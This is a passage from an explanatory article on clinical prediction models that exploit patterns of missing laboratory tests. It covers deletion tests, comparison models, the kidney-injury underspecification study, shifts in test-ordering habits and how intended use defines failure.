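A comparison model helps to separate these explanations. The simplest is a model of the same type, refitted on the complete records without albumin as an input, so it cannot respond to a missing albumin result. In the example of 1,000 patients, it would predict 3.6% for everyone. The model that uses missingness predicts 12% for the same records after albumin is deleted. The difference of 8.4 percentage points estimates how much that model raises its prediction because albumin is missing.

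The evaluator can also compare the original and refitted models' scores for individual patients. If calcium is available, the refitted model will give it more weight, as a values-only model should when albumin is missing. The comparison shows whether the scores differ by about the same amount for everyone or only for certain patients.

Refitting on all patients, including those who never had an albumin test, estimates a slightly different risk. If the 1,000 complete records came with 400 others whose risk was 12%, the refitted model would predict 6%, the risk for all 1,400. Fitting both versions is useful. Case mix is an unlikely explanation when the original model's predictions lie well outside the range between the two refitted models' predictions, as its prediction of 12% does here.

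Neither version shows the effect of the software's imputation method, because neither has missing results to fill in. To show that effect, the evaluator trains a second kind of comparison model by taking the complete training records, deleting results at random, and using the same type of model and the same imputation as the original. Because the deletions carry no information about the outcome, this model could not have learned a shortcut from them. If its average prediction shifts as much as the original's in the deletion test, the cause is probably the imputation. If the original's shifts much more, the original has probably learned something from the real missing results.

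### The kidney-injury experiment

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known experiment of this general kind. The paper examines whether equally accurate models rely on the same information. One of its cases is a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead and updates its prediction every six hours. The records came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and covered 703,782 patients between 2011 and 2015.

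Kidney injury was about equally common at all times of day, but the tests doctors ordered varied with the time of day. Most patients had creatinine measured in the early morning as part of a broad routine panel. Those who needed closer monitoring also had it measured later in the day, often as part of a smaller panel.

| Time of day | Creatinine measurements | Kidney injury, all patients | Kidney injury, patients with a measurement |
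|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 am | 332,743 | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| 6 am to noon | 320,068 | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Noon to 6 pm | 89,379 | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| 6 pm to midnight | 67,765 | 2.4% | 9.2% |

A network could therefore use when a test was done, and which tests accompanied it, as signs that a doctor was worried. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks on the same data, five of each of three recurrent types (SRU, UGRNN and LSTM). Networks of the same type differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

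They then shifted each patient's record in the test data to a different time of day. Next, they also removed all blood tests except the seven in the basic metabolic panel, which include creatinine. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of cases that the model detects. They adjusted this area for how common kidney injury was, and a higher value means better accuracy.

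The averages below come from the published scores of the 15 networks. The figures in brackets are the differences between the best and worst networks.

| Original time of day | Unaltered records | Time shifted | Time shifted and tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 am | 35.0 (1.21) | 34.3 (1.64) | 33.3 (1.96) |
| 6 am to noon | 34.4 (1.14) | 34.0 (1.40) | 33.0 (1.64) |
| Noon to 6 pm | 36.7 (1.22) | 36.2 (1.45) | 35.2 (1.77) |
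| 6 pm to midnight | 37.4 (1.14) | 36.9 (1.41) | 35.9 (1.73) |

Accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points in total, but the networks' scores became more spread out. Even networks that had been equally accurate lost different amounts. For the early morning, the SRU and UGRNN networks both averaged 34.7 on unaltered records, but after both changes the SRU networks had lost 2.2 points and the UGRNN networks 1.3.

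The random seed alone made a difference. Two LSTM networks that differed only in their seed scored 35.4 and 35.5 in the early morning, and lost 1.2 and 1.8 points. D'Amour and colleagues also counted how often the alterations moved these networks' scores across the alarm threshold. When early-morning records kept their time of day and only the choice of tests changed, this happened 1,668 times with one network and 1,845 times with the other. Only 601 of these changes were the same in both. The changes overall affected only about one in 200 creatinine measurements.

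The experiment does not cleanly isolate a missing-measurement shortcut, because removing tests also removes their values, which D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge carry useful information about the patient. They also note that kidney function varies over the day. About 85% of the changed decisions in the early morning went from alarm to no alarm. Losing information could explain this, because it pulls high scores towards the average, as it did for patients with low albumin in the deletion example. Training a comparison network on only the seven tests would have shown how much of the fall to expect from the lost information alone.

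The differences between networks show that the training data and the accuracy score did not determine how much a network relied on the timing and selection of tests. An evaluator who tests one version of a model therefore cannot assume that the result applies to a retrained version, even if the code and data are the same.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) describes a way to find the patient subgroups in which this kind of disagreement between clinical models is greatest. It uses death in hospital as the outcome and a combined test set of about 50,600 admissions from MIMIC-IV and a second US intensive care database. The data include a missingness indicator for every input with filled-in values. Models may disagree partly because they use these indicators differently, and a deletion test on each model could measure those differences.

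### Retraining on complete records

Researchers sometimes train a new model that cannot learn from missing results, instead of altering the test records. Hill, Jain and colleagues (2023) did this for a rare blood cancer in *Integrative Prognostic Machine Learning Models in Mantle Cell Lymphoma*. They used gradient boosting to predict whether the disease would be aggressive, meaning that the patient relapsed, got worse after the first treatment or died before treatment. Their data covered 794 patients at a Texas cancer centre and 129 features, including blood tests, chromosome changes and gene mutations. To test how well the software handled missing data, they trained another model on the 616 patients with complete chromosome results.

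| Model | Test patients | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, all patients | 199 | 0.83 | 69% | 82% |
| All features, patients with complete chromosome results | 155 | 0.80 | 59% | 89% |
| Clinical features only, all patients | 199 | 0.80 | 68% | 75% |

Hill and colleagues concluded that including patients with missing data had not reduced performance. The comparison is compatible with that conclusion but provides little evidence about shortcuts. The two AUCs were measured on different test patients, and the one for complete chromosome results has a margin of error of roughly ±0.07. The second model was also trained on fewer patients. Its records were complete only for chromosomes, since just 299 of the 616 patients had any mutation data.

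Those remaining gaps could matter because genetic data were missing more often for patients diagnosed in earlier years, who had also had more time to relapse. A model could use a missing mutation result as a sign of an early diagnosis. However, the clinical model had no genetic inputs and its AUC was only 0.03 lower, so the genetic results and their gaps together added little to accuracy.

A test that retrains the model always tests a different model. If the gap-using model in the deletion example were retrained on complete records, its training data would contain no missing albumin results, so it could not learn to predict 12% for one. Its accuracy would show whether a model can predict well without using the gaps, but not whether the original model, which would still produce patients' scores, uses them. The comparison models described earlier avoid this problem because they serve only as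 benchmarks for the original model, which remains the one being tested.

D'Amour and colleagues retrained an LSTM network without the time of each record. It scored 36.8, slightly above the range of 34.6 to 36.6 that they report for the 15 networks, so it did not need the time. Yet a small add-on classifier could work out the time of day from the retrained network with 85% accuracy, because other inputs still reflected it.

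### Retraining with hidden values

Another option is to hide some of the measured values at random during training, as in Deep Profiler. This removes the link between missing values and the outcome only if all the missing values were hidden artificially, which requires starting with complete records.

The way developers hide values during training also changes what a model learns. *Coefficient of Variation Masking* (2025) compares random hiding with a scheme that accounts for how much each laboratory test varies, using models trained to reconstruct hidden results in hospital records. When the researchers added noise to patients' earlier results, the average error rose by 9.8% in models trained with the new scheme and by 4.7% in models trained with random hiding. They interpret this as deeper reliance on each patient's history. Because training can change how much a model depends on past results,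 a finding about a model trained with hidden values may not apply to one trained without them.

Developers can also train a model to rely less on inputs that are often missing. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) proposes training methods, including one for decision trees, that keep accuracy high while limiting how often a prediction depends on a missing value. A tree might use albumin only in a branch where nearly everyone has a result. Fewer patients then need an estimated value, but the model can still depend on the missingness pattern, because the method deliberately uses regularities in which values are missing.

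### Leaving out selectively ordered tests

If doctors order certain tests mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease, developers can leave those tests out. Qiao, Long and colleagues (2026) did so in *Explainable machine learning using pretreatment complete blood count parameters and demographic characteristics*, a study of stomach cancer at a hospital in Hanzhong, China. They left out tumour markers, proteins whose levels rise in some cancers, because these were available for some of the patients with cancer but not systematically for those with benign stomach disease. They reasoned that a model given either the values or the availability of these markers could separate the groups by how doctors had ordered tests.

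The model used only age, sex and four blood cell counts. In 735 patients from a later period, 177 of them with cancer, its AUC was 0.831 (95% confidence interval 0.798 to 0.864). None of the six inputs was missing for anyone, so missing results cannot have contributed directly to this figure. Men made up 74.6% of the patients with cancer and 38.2% of the others, so sex alone would give an AUC of 0.68, and the blood counts do not account for all of the model's performance.

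Qiao and colleagues did not report a model that included the tumour markers, so we cannot tell from their results how large the shortcut would have been or how much useful information they lost by leaving the markers out. The reduced models for kidney injury in the previous section can be compared with the full model because it was tested on the same patients.

Missing tests also affected who was in the study. Among candidates with confirmed identities, 5 of 743 with cancer (0.7%) had no usable blood count, compared with 441 of 2,365 with benign disease (18.6%). Many of the latter were outpatients. The researchers excluded all patients without a usable blood count and acknowledge that this may have biased the selection. Excluding them prevents the model from using a missing blood count as a sign of benign disease, but its measured accuracy applies only to people whose doctors had ordered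 a blood count. If the excluded patients were healthier, the remaining benign cases may have been harder to distinguish from cancer than typical outpatients.

### Cohorts in which everyone has the same tests

Some research cohorts and screening programmes give every participant the same tests at set times, so whether a panel is complete doesn't depend on what a doctor suspected. The Ankara hospital where researchers tested the COVID-19 version of Deep Profiler came close to this, since almost no results were missing there.

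A protocol is most informative if the study also records which tests the doctors would have ordered anyway. Suppose doctors at a clinic would have ordered albumin for 1,000 patients, the same ones as in the deletion example, and not for another 400. A study measures it in all 1,400:

| Albumin | Risk among those the doctors would have tested | Risk among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
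| Normal | 16 of 800 (2%) | 18 of 300 (6%) |
| All | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 48 of 400 (12%) |

Ordinary records would supply only the final row of the last column, so nobody could tell whether low albumin explained the 12% risk. The protocol shows that it mostly did not. At each albumin level, patients whom doctors would not have tested had three times the risk of those they would have tested, so the absence of an order added information about risk beyond the albumin value.

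The hypothetical model that uses missingness learned from patients whom doctors had chosen to test, and it predicts a 10% risk for low albumin and 2% for normal albumin. When the study provides albumin results for all 1,400 patients, the model predicts 52 cases, but 84 occur. A model that estimated risk from albumin alone would predict 16.7% for low results and 3.1% for normal ones, which gives the correct total of 84. The clinic's ordinary records could not have provided those two figures. Catoire and colleagues note that it may be impossible to learn the risk given the values alone when values are missing not at random.

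Comparing predicted and observed cases in a protocol cohort is a useful test, and it can show that a model overestimates or underestimates risk. If doctors order lactate mainly for patients who are deteriorating, a model may associate any lactate result with higher risk and overestimate the risk when everyone has one. But research participants may also be healthier than clinic patients, which could cause a similar overestimate. Deleting results from the cohort to match the clinic's pattern of missing tests helps to separate the two explanations, because the participants stay the same.

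### Hospitals with different ordering habits

Doctors at different hospitals order tests for different reasons, so moving a model to another hospital changes the missingness pattern without anyone deleting values. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) lists patient populations, measurement frequency and test-ordering policies among the ways hospital data sets may differ. Any of these differences could reduce the model's accuracy at the new hospital.

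Routine records may not be enough to tell them apart. Shahin and colleagues construct an example in which two hospitals differ by 9.6 percentage points among patients whom a computer summary of the record places in the same group. The following rates are invented to give the same difference. The summary labels each patient as likely or unlikely to have sepsis, and the table shows how many patients had a lactate test:

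| Hospital | Share labelled likely | Tested, among those labelled likely | Tested, among those labelled unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 77% | 32% |
| B | 34% | 68% | 23% |

Two explanations fit this table equally well. The first is that the hospitals have the same ordering habits but different patients. Exactly this table would result if 70% of patients at hospital A and 30% at hospital B had sepsis, the label were wrong for 10% of patients, and both hospitals tested 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of the others, because patients with the same label would be more likely to have sepsis at hospital A. The second explanation is that the label is always right and doctors at hospital A order more tests.

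Outside information could help distinguish the two explanations. Shahin and colleagues suggest having experts decide which patients really had sepsis and comparing their decisions with the summary. If the label were wrong for much more or much less than 10% of patients, that would count against the first explanation. An evaluator who wants to know why a model does worse at a second hospital needs the same kind of evidence, such as expert review of a sample of charts or a period in which the hospital gives every patient the same tests.

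With simulated patients, an evaluator can change only the test-ordering habits. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) takes this approach and lets the reasons for missing data differ between a model's development, validation and use. An evaluator can make a similar comparison with real patients if a hospital suddenly changes a standard order set, for example by adding albumin to the panel for all new admissions. Patients admitted in the months before and after the change should be much alike, so a jump in average predicted risk without a jump in the disease rate would suggest that the model had been using the absence of an albumin result.

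## When reliance on test ordering is a fault

A model that relies on which tests doctors order can be accurate for years. Researchers disagree about whether developers should allow this reliance, partly because they have different uses for the models in mind.

### The case for using test orders

Doctors often order a test because of something the database doesn't record, such as how a patient looks or what a relative said, so the order itself can contain information that none of the results do. Groenwold gives the example of a family doctor who has never measured a patient's cholesterol, probably because the patient's risk of heart disease seemed low. That patient may have a better outlook than one whose cholesterol was measured, even if the result was good.

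Catoire and colleagues base the argument on the two risks from the previous section. They call the risk given the measured values alone "missingness-unconditional" and the risk given both the values and the missingness pattern "missingness-conditional". As long as ordering habits stay the same, a perfect model of the second risk is at least as accurate as a perfect model of the first, because it uses more information.

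The missingness-conditional risk is also easier to learn. Every record shows which tests are missing alongside the measured values, so developers can estimate the risk for each pattern of missing tests directly, whatever caused it. The risk given the values alone may be impossible to learn from ordinary records, as in the albumin example in the previous section.

*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for using the pattern of missing values. The study predicted bloodstream infections in patients with a catheter in a large vein, using 30,862 periods of catheter use at a Belgian hospital in 2012 and 2013, of which 970 (3.1%) were followed by an infection. Models with missingness indicators had an AUC of up to 0.782, compared with 0.776 for filling gaps with the median or most common value and 0.768 for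 filling them by regression. The gains were small, but the indicators also gave the best overall accuracy, measured by a rescaled Brier score, on every day from catheter placement to day 14.

Sisk and colleagues see no problem with using such information if the model is used only in the setting where it was developed. They warn that the model may not work as well where staff follow different rules about what to measure.

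### The case against

One objection is that settings rarely stay the same. Gao and colleagues, citing a 2020 editorial by van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons, *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method*, warn that using missingness indicators means assuming the reasons for missing data will not change. Suppose nurses write a note after a routine check only if they find a problem, so a missing note suggests that the patient is well. If the hospital starts requiring nurses to tick a box after every check, a missing entry no longer suggests this.

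For example, one of the model's inputs concerned ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and doctors at the study hospital rarely ordered it after 2017. The researchers trained and tested their models on patients from the same two years, so the good results for indicators cannot show how well the models would have performed after that change.

The other objection is that the model may tell doctors only what they already suspect. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (2025) raises this concern about specialised laboratory tests and cites a model for detecting sepsis early as an example. If a doctor orders a test because sepsis seems likely, and the order raises the sepsis score, the alert comes after the doctor has thought of sepsis.

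To judge whether these objections apply to a model, an evaluator needs to know whether the orders exist when it makes its prediction, whether doctors will keep ordering tests for the same reasons, and whether the prediction adds anything to what the doctor already suspects.

### Orders that come too late

In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (2021), Singh, Sato and Ohkuma compared predictions made from a patient's whole record with predictions made during the stay. They trained and tested a recurrent neural network on 48,336 intensive care records, with and without an indicator of whether each input was missing.

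For the first three tasks in the table, the network received the whole record and made one prediction at the end. For the last task, it made a prediction every hour from the data available by then, and the correct answer became "sepsis" six hours before the diagnosis.

| Task | AUC without indicators | AUC with indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Length of stay, split at three days | 0.737 | 0.814 |
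| Sepsis at any time during the stay | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The indicators helped in every task that used the whole record, but not in the hourly one. The network detected more cases of sepsis earlier with the indicators, but it also raised more false alarms. The 95% confidence intervals for the hourly task overlap (0.75 to 0.78 without indicators and 0.74 to 0.77 with them), so the study shows no benefit but does not establish that the indicators worsened performance.

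A likely reason for the difference is that the whole record includes tests that doctors ordered after they had recognised sepsis. A network that has to give a warning during the stay can't use tests that haven't been ordered yet. The study doesn't separate this effect from other differences between the tasks. For example, the whole record also shows how long the patient stayed, and patients with sepsis at the test hospital stayed for 59 hours on average, compared with 37 for the others.

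The study is now five years old and tested only one type of network, but an evaluator can run the same comparison on a newer model. If indicators help only when the model sees the whole record, the published accuracy of that version is little evidence of its value as a warning.

### A standard admission panel

The same researchers report mixed evidence on changes of setting. They trained the sepsis network at one US hospital system and tested it at another, so the gain from 0.889 to 0.907 survived a change of hospital. But they describe a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which many entries used missingness features. Scores fell substantially at a third hospital system whose data the competitors had never seen. The fall was larger for entries with elaborate versions of these features than for those with simple indicators or none. The entries differed in other respects too, so the features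 may not have caused the larger fall.

An invented example shows what can happen when a single hospital changes its rules. Of 10,000 patients admitted each year, doctors order a lactate test for the 2,000 who worry them. Some patients later deteriorate:

| Lactate | Patients | Patients who deteriorate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Normal | 1,500 | 90 | 6% |
| Not ordered | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |

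A gap-using model learns these three risks. The hospital then adds lactate to a standard panel for every admission. The same kinds of patients arrive, but the laboratory now finds raised lactate in 400 of the 8,000 whom doctors would not have tested. Those 400 have no other worrying signs, so only 16 of them (4%) deteriorate. Among all 10,000 patients, the risk is 12.9% with raised lactate and 1.7% with normal lactate.

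The table compares the model that uses whether a test result is missing with one that uses only the result's value. The values-only model predicts those two risks for patients with a result and the overall risk of 2.7% for patients without one.

| | Gap-using model | Values-only model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the panel | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| AUC after the panel | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Predicted cases before the panel (270 occur) | 270 | 306 |
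| Predicted cases after the panel (270 occur) | 726 | 270 |

Before the change, the model that uses missingness predicts much better. The values-only model assigns the lowest risk to tested patients with normal lactate, although they are six times as likely to deteriorate as untested patients.

After the change, the gap-using model predicts 2.7 times too many cases. With an alert threshold of 5% risk, it used to flag 2,000 patients a year and now flags all 10,000. The model also underestimates the risk for any patient whose blood sample clots in the tube. It predicts 1% because the result is missing, but the result is now missing by accident, and the patient's actual risk is 2.7%.

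Refitting the model on new data would correct the predicted risks but leave the AUC at 0.67. The old test orders showed which patients had worried a doctor, and the new records no longer contain that information. The hospital could recover it by asking staff to rate every patient on arrival.

The complete-panel check, run before the change, would have given an AUC of 0.65 for the tested patients, close to the later 0.67. But it would not have shown that the model was about to overestimate risk, because the model's predictions for tested patients were correct at the time.

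The values-only model also has a practical drawback. To train it before the change, the hospital would have had to measure lactate in some of the 8,000 patients whom doctors had not tested.

### When doctors react to the model

The switch to a standard panel is easy to notice because the share of patients with a lactate result jumps from 20% to 100%. A change in why doctors order a test can be harder to notice because the number of tests may stay the same. Groenwold describes a feedback loop in which doctors learn that a test affects the model's predictions and start ordering it for different patients. A missing result then no longer carries the same information about the patient.

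Groenwold illustrates this with 20,000 simulated patients. Their risk depends on one predictor that doctors can measure and another that never appears in the record. The measurable predictor is missing for about half the patients, mostly those at lower risk. He trained models on these data and applied them to 20,000 new patients under four different ordering habits. The average error is the predicted risk minus the actual risk, in percentage points.

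| Who has the predictor measured, when the model is in use | Indicator model: AUC | Indicator model: average error | Multiple imputation: AUC | Multiple imputation: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patients as before | 0.699 | −0.4 | 0.622 | −0.5 |
| Everyone | 0.663 | +10.4 | 0.663 | −4.2 |
| A random half | 0.541 | −2.4 | 0.663 | −4.3 |
| Nobody | 0.500 | −15.1 | – | – |

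Multiple imputation fills each gap with a plausible value drawn at random, normally several times, though Groenwold drew only once. The indicator model is better than multiple imputation as long as ordering habits stay the same. When everyone has the measurement, as with a standard panel, the indicator model overestimates risk by about ten percentage points. It ranks patients worst when the usual number have the measurement but who has it is random, except for the case in which nobody has it.

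The AUC of 0.663 for multiple imputation with a random half missing is too good to expect in practice, because Groenwold's imputation used the outcome, which isn't known when the model makes a prediction for a new patient. Without the outcome, no method could reach an AUC above about 0.60 in that scenario, based on his formula for the patients' risk. The indicator model's 0.541 is still well below that limit.

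Groenwold suggests that the form of the model affects how likely such a loop is. If software runs in the background and flags high-risk patients, doctors may not know which inputs it uses, and their measurement habits may hardly change. A printed score chart lists the inputs, so doctors are more likely to change what they measure. He stresses that his results come from a single artificial data set.

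A hospital can detect this kind of change by tracking both how many patients have each test and how common the outcome is among untested patients. In the lactate example, 80 of the 8,000 untested patients deteriorate. If doctors tested the same number of patients but chose them at random, about 216 of the untested patients would. After such a shift, Gao and colleagues recommend finding out whether and how the causes of the missing data have changed before recalibrating the model.

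### Matching the methods across development, testing and use

A model can also fail because people handle missing values differently at different stages, even if doctors' test-ordering habits never change. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* compares combinations of methods in 600 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has 100,000 patients for developing a logistic regression and another 100,000 for testing it. The model has two inputs, one of which is missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients.

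The researchers compared filling gaps with the mean, regression imputation, multiple imputation, separate models for each pattern, and leaving out incomplete records. They looked for combinations that kept the model accurate in use and gave an honest estimate of that accuracy beforehand. Their recommendations depend on whether users may leave inputs blank:

- If every input must be present, develop and test the model on complete data, or use multiple imputation that includes the outcome.
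- If inputs may be missing, handle them in the same way during development, testing and use.

The error in the estimated accuracy depended mainly on how the researchers handled missing values in the test data, and much less on how they had developed the model. Anyone evaluating somebody else's model should therefore handle missing values as its users will, even if the developers handled them differently.

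Current practice often falls short of this. The paper's example is QRISK, which estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits a model for patients with complete data, but the software replaces a new patient's missing values with average or most common values. The researchers suggest that such a tool would ideally have separate models for complete and incomplete records. *Overcoming Missing Data* (2025), a review of models that predict cardiovascular risk in people with type 2 diabetes, found that only 7 of the 13 studies that both developed and externally tested a model handled missing data the same way in both stages.

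The recommendation to match testing with use is partly true by definition, because the simulation measures error as the difference from the matching method's result. The researchers also checked their findings on 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, of whom 204 died within 90 days. The results broadly agreed with the simulation, although regression and multiple imputation were closer to interchangeable. Neither part of the study tested a model that relies on missingness indicators alone.

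Matched methods don't protect a model from a change in ordering. In the lactate example, the predictions go wrong even though the software handles missing results the same way throughout. The simulation also shows why a hospital may struggle to predict the effect of a new standard panel from its old records. When the chance that a result was missing depended on its value, none of the methods for handling missing results in the test data gave an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy with complete data.

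Developers can choose how to handle missing values separately for each input. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* (2022) bases this choice on which values will be missing when doctors use the model. It specifies missing-value indicators for tests such as cholesterol, because the decision to order one may reflect the patient's health, and multiple imputation for inputs that should always be available. If a condition such as diabetes isn't recorded, the developers will assume the patient doesn't have it.

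### The two risks in trauma patients

Catoire and colleagues compared models of the two risks in 678 patients at a trauma centre in Bordeaux, of whom 147 (21.7%) had severe injuries. The inputs were age, altered mental status, a blood-clotting disorder and hypoxaemia, meaning that the patient needed oxygen. Only age was always available.

They point out that staff may skip the oxygen measurement in patients who look stable. In these data, however, the hypoxaemia value was missing more often for patients with severe injuries (32.7%) than for the others (13.7%), so it is unsafe to guess what a missing value means without checking. Predicting severe injury only from whether this value is missing would give an AUC of about 0.59.

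The table gives Brier scores (lower is better). Separate models for each pattern of missing inputs and multiple imputation with indicators are both meant to estimate the risk given the pattern, while multiple imputation alone is meant to estimate the risk regardless of it. The row for two or three missing inputs averages the published scores for four rare patterns, weighted by the number of patients.

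| Missing inputs | Patients | Separate models | Multiple imputation | Multiple imputation with indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 424 | 0.129 | 0.229 | 0.298 |
| Hypoxaemia | 93 | 0.227 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clotting disorder | 78 | 0.178 | 0.207 | 0.345 |
| Mental status | 45 | 0.252 | 0.240 | 0.340 |
| Two or three inputs | 38 | 0.283 | 0.213 | 0.298 |
| All patients | 678 | 0.165 | 0.228 | 0.299 |

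Separate models did best overall, which Catoire and colleagues take as a sign that the pattern of missing data carries information about injury. Most of the advantage came from patients with complete data. Separate models did worse than multiple imputation when mental status was missing and for the rare patterns combined, probably because few patients were available to fit those models.

The comparison is weak evidence for choosing one risk over the other. Predicting 21.7% for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.170, better than either version of multiple imputation and almost as good as the separate models. A model that uses patients' symptoms should not do worse than a constant prediction, so the imputation models must have had a problem other than the choice of risk. Catoire and colleagues suggest that the version with indicators needed interaction terms, which would let the effect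 of one input depend on whether another is missing.

Catoire and colleagues did not test what happens when ordering habits change. They argue on theoretical grounds that a model that correctly estimates risk without using the pattern of missing tests would be unaffected, while the extra accuracy from using the pattern could disappear. Developers therefore have to weigh a measurable gain in accuracy against a possible loss whose size they can only guess. Catoire and colleagues recommend stating which risk a model is meant to predict before designing it.

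### Whether the prediction adds to the doctor's suspicion

A model can pass every test of stability and still be of little use if its warnings come after doctors have acted. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders blood cultures, the model raises an alert at 2 pm, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 6 pm. The alert came four hours before the patient met the definition, but two hours after the doctor suspected sepsis.

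To find out how often this happens, an evaluator can count only the scores that came before the first sign of suspicion, such as an order for blood cultures or antibiotics. Here are the steps with invented numbers:

1. Start with the usual result. Of 100 patients with sepsis, the model flags 80 before they meet the definition. It also flags 20% of patients without sepsis, so the AUC of the alert is 0.80.
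2. Remove patients whose doctors ordered cultures before the model's first score, because no alert could have come in time. Suppose this leaves 80 of the patients with sepsis.
3. For the others, discard all scores from the time of the order onwards. The model now flags 30 of the 80 patients with sepsis, or 38%.
4. Treat patients without sepsis in the same way. Many never have cultures, so their scores would otherwise cover a longer period and give more chances for a false alarm. The evaluator can pair each of them with a patient who has sepsis and stop counting at the same number of hours after admission. Suppose the model flags 15% of them.

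The AUC of the alert falls from 0.80 to 0.61. Some of the fall may be due to case mix, because the patients doctors recognise immediately are probably also the easiest for a model to identify. The lower AUC still counts against the model, because the remaining patients are the ones an early warning could help.

This evaluation can still miss earlier signs of a doctor's concern. For example, a slightly worried doctor may order a lactate test hours before ordering cultures. A more direct approach is to ask doctors to record their own risk estimates before they see the score, and then measure how much the score improves on those estimates. If that is impractical, the order-only model's prediction can be used in place of the doctor's estimate. If adding the full model's score to that prediction hardly improves accuracy, the score adds little to the information already in doctors' orders.

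A model that reflects one person's suspicion may still help someone else. For example, a nurse in charge of several wards may not know which patients the doctors on each ward are worried about.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, asks researchers to describe how they handled missing data and how users should deal with unavailable inputs. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the quality of such studies, asks reviewers to consider whether the researchers handled missing data appropriately. A study can satisfy both without showing whether its model relies on which tests were ordered.

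Readers could better judge this if researchers also reported why each test may be missing, which tests have been ordered when the model makes its prediction, whether they expect ordering to change, and which of the two risks the model predicts.

### How the intended use defines failure

The same result can be acceptable for one use and disqualifying for another:

| Intended use | Is reliance on orders a fault? | Result that would count as failure |
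|---|---|---|
| Planning beds at the hospital that supplied the data | Not while ordering habits last | Predicted and observed totals drift apart after a change in ordering |
| Warning ward staff about sepsis | Yes, if the orders reflect suspicion of sepsis | Accuracy close to chance before doctors act |
| Choosing whom to invite for cancer screening, across many clinics | Usually, because clinics order tests for different reasons | A large shift in risk when the evaluator deletes results, or poor calibration at a new clinic |
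| A calculator that requires every input | Yes, if the developers learned the risks only from patients whom doctors chose to test | Predicted risks are too high or too low when everyone has the tests |

Singh, Sato and Ohkuma found that missingness features helped most in predicting length of stay, and they likewise suggest that these features are best suited to administrative tasks of this kind. A manager forecasting how many beds will be free on Friday has no reason to mind if the forecast relies on what doctors already suspect.

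The cancer models built with Deep Profiler have the more demanding purpose of helping doctors decide whom to encourage to have a diagnostic test. Doctors may have ordered some of the blood tests in that study after deciding on the diagnostic procedure, for example to prepare a patient for a colonoscopy. An evaluator with access to the records could repeat the analysis using only blood tests from before the referral. If accuracy fell sharply, the models would do little to help doctors choose whom to refer, even if ordering habits never changed.
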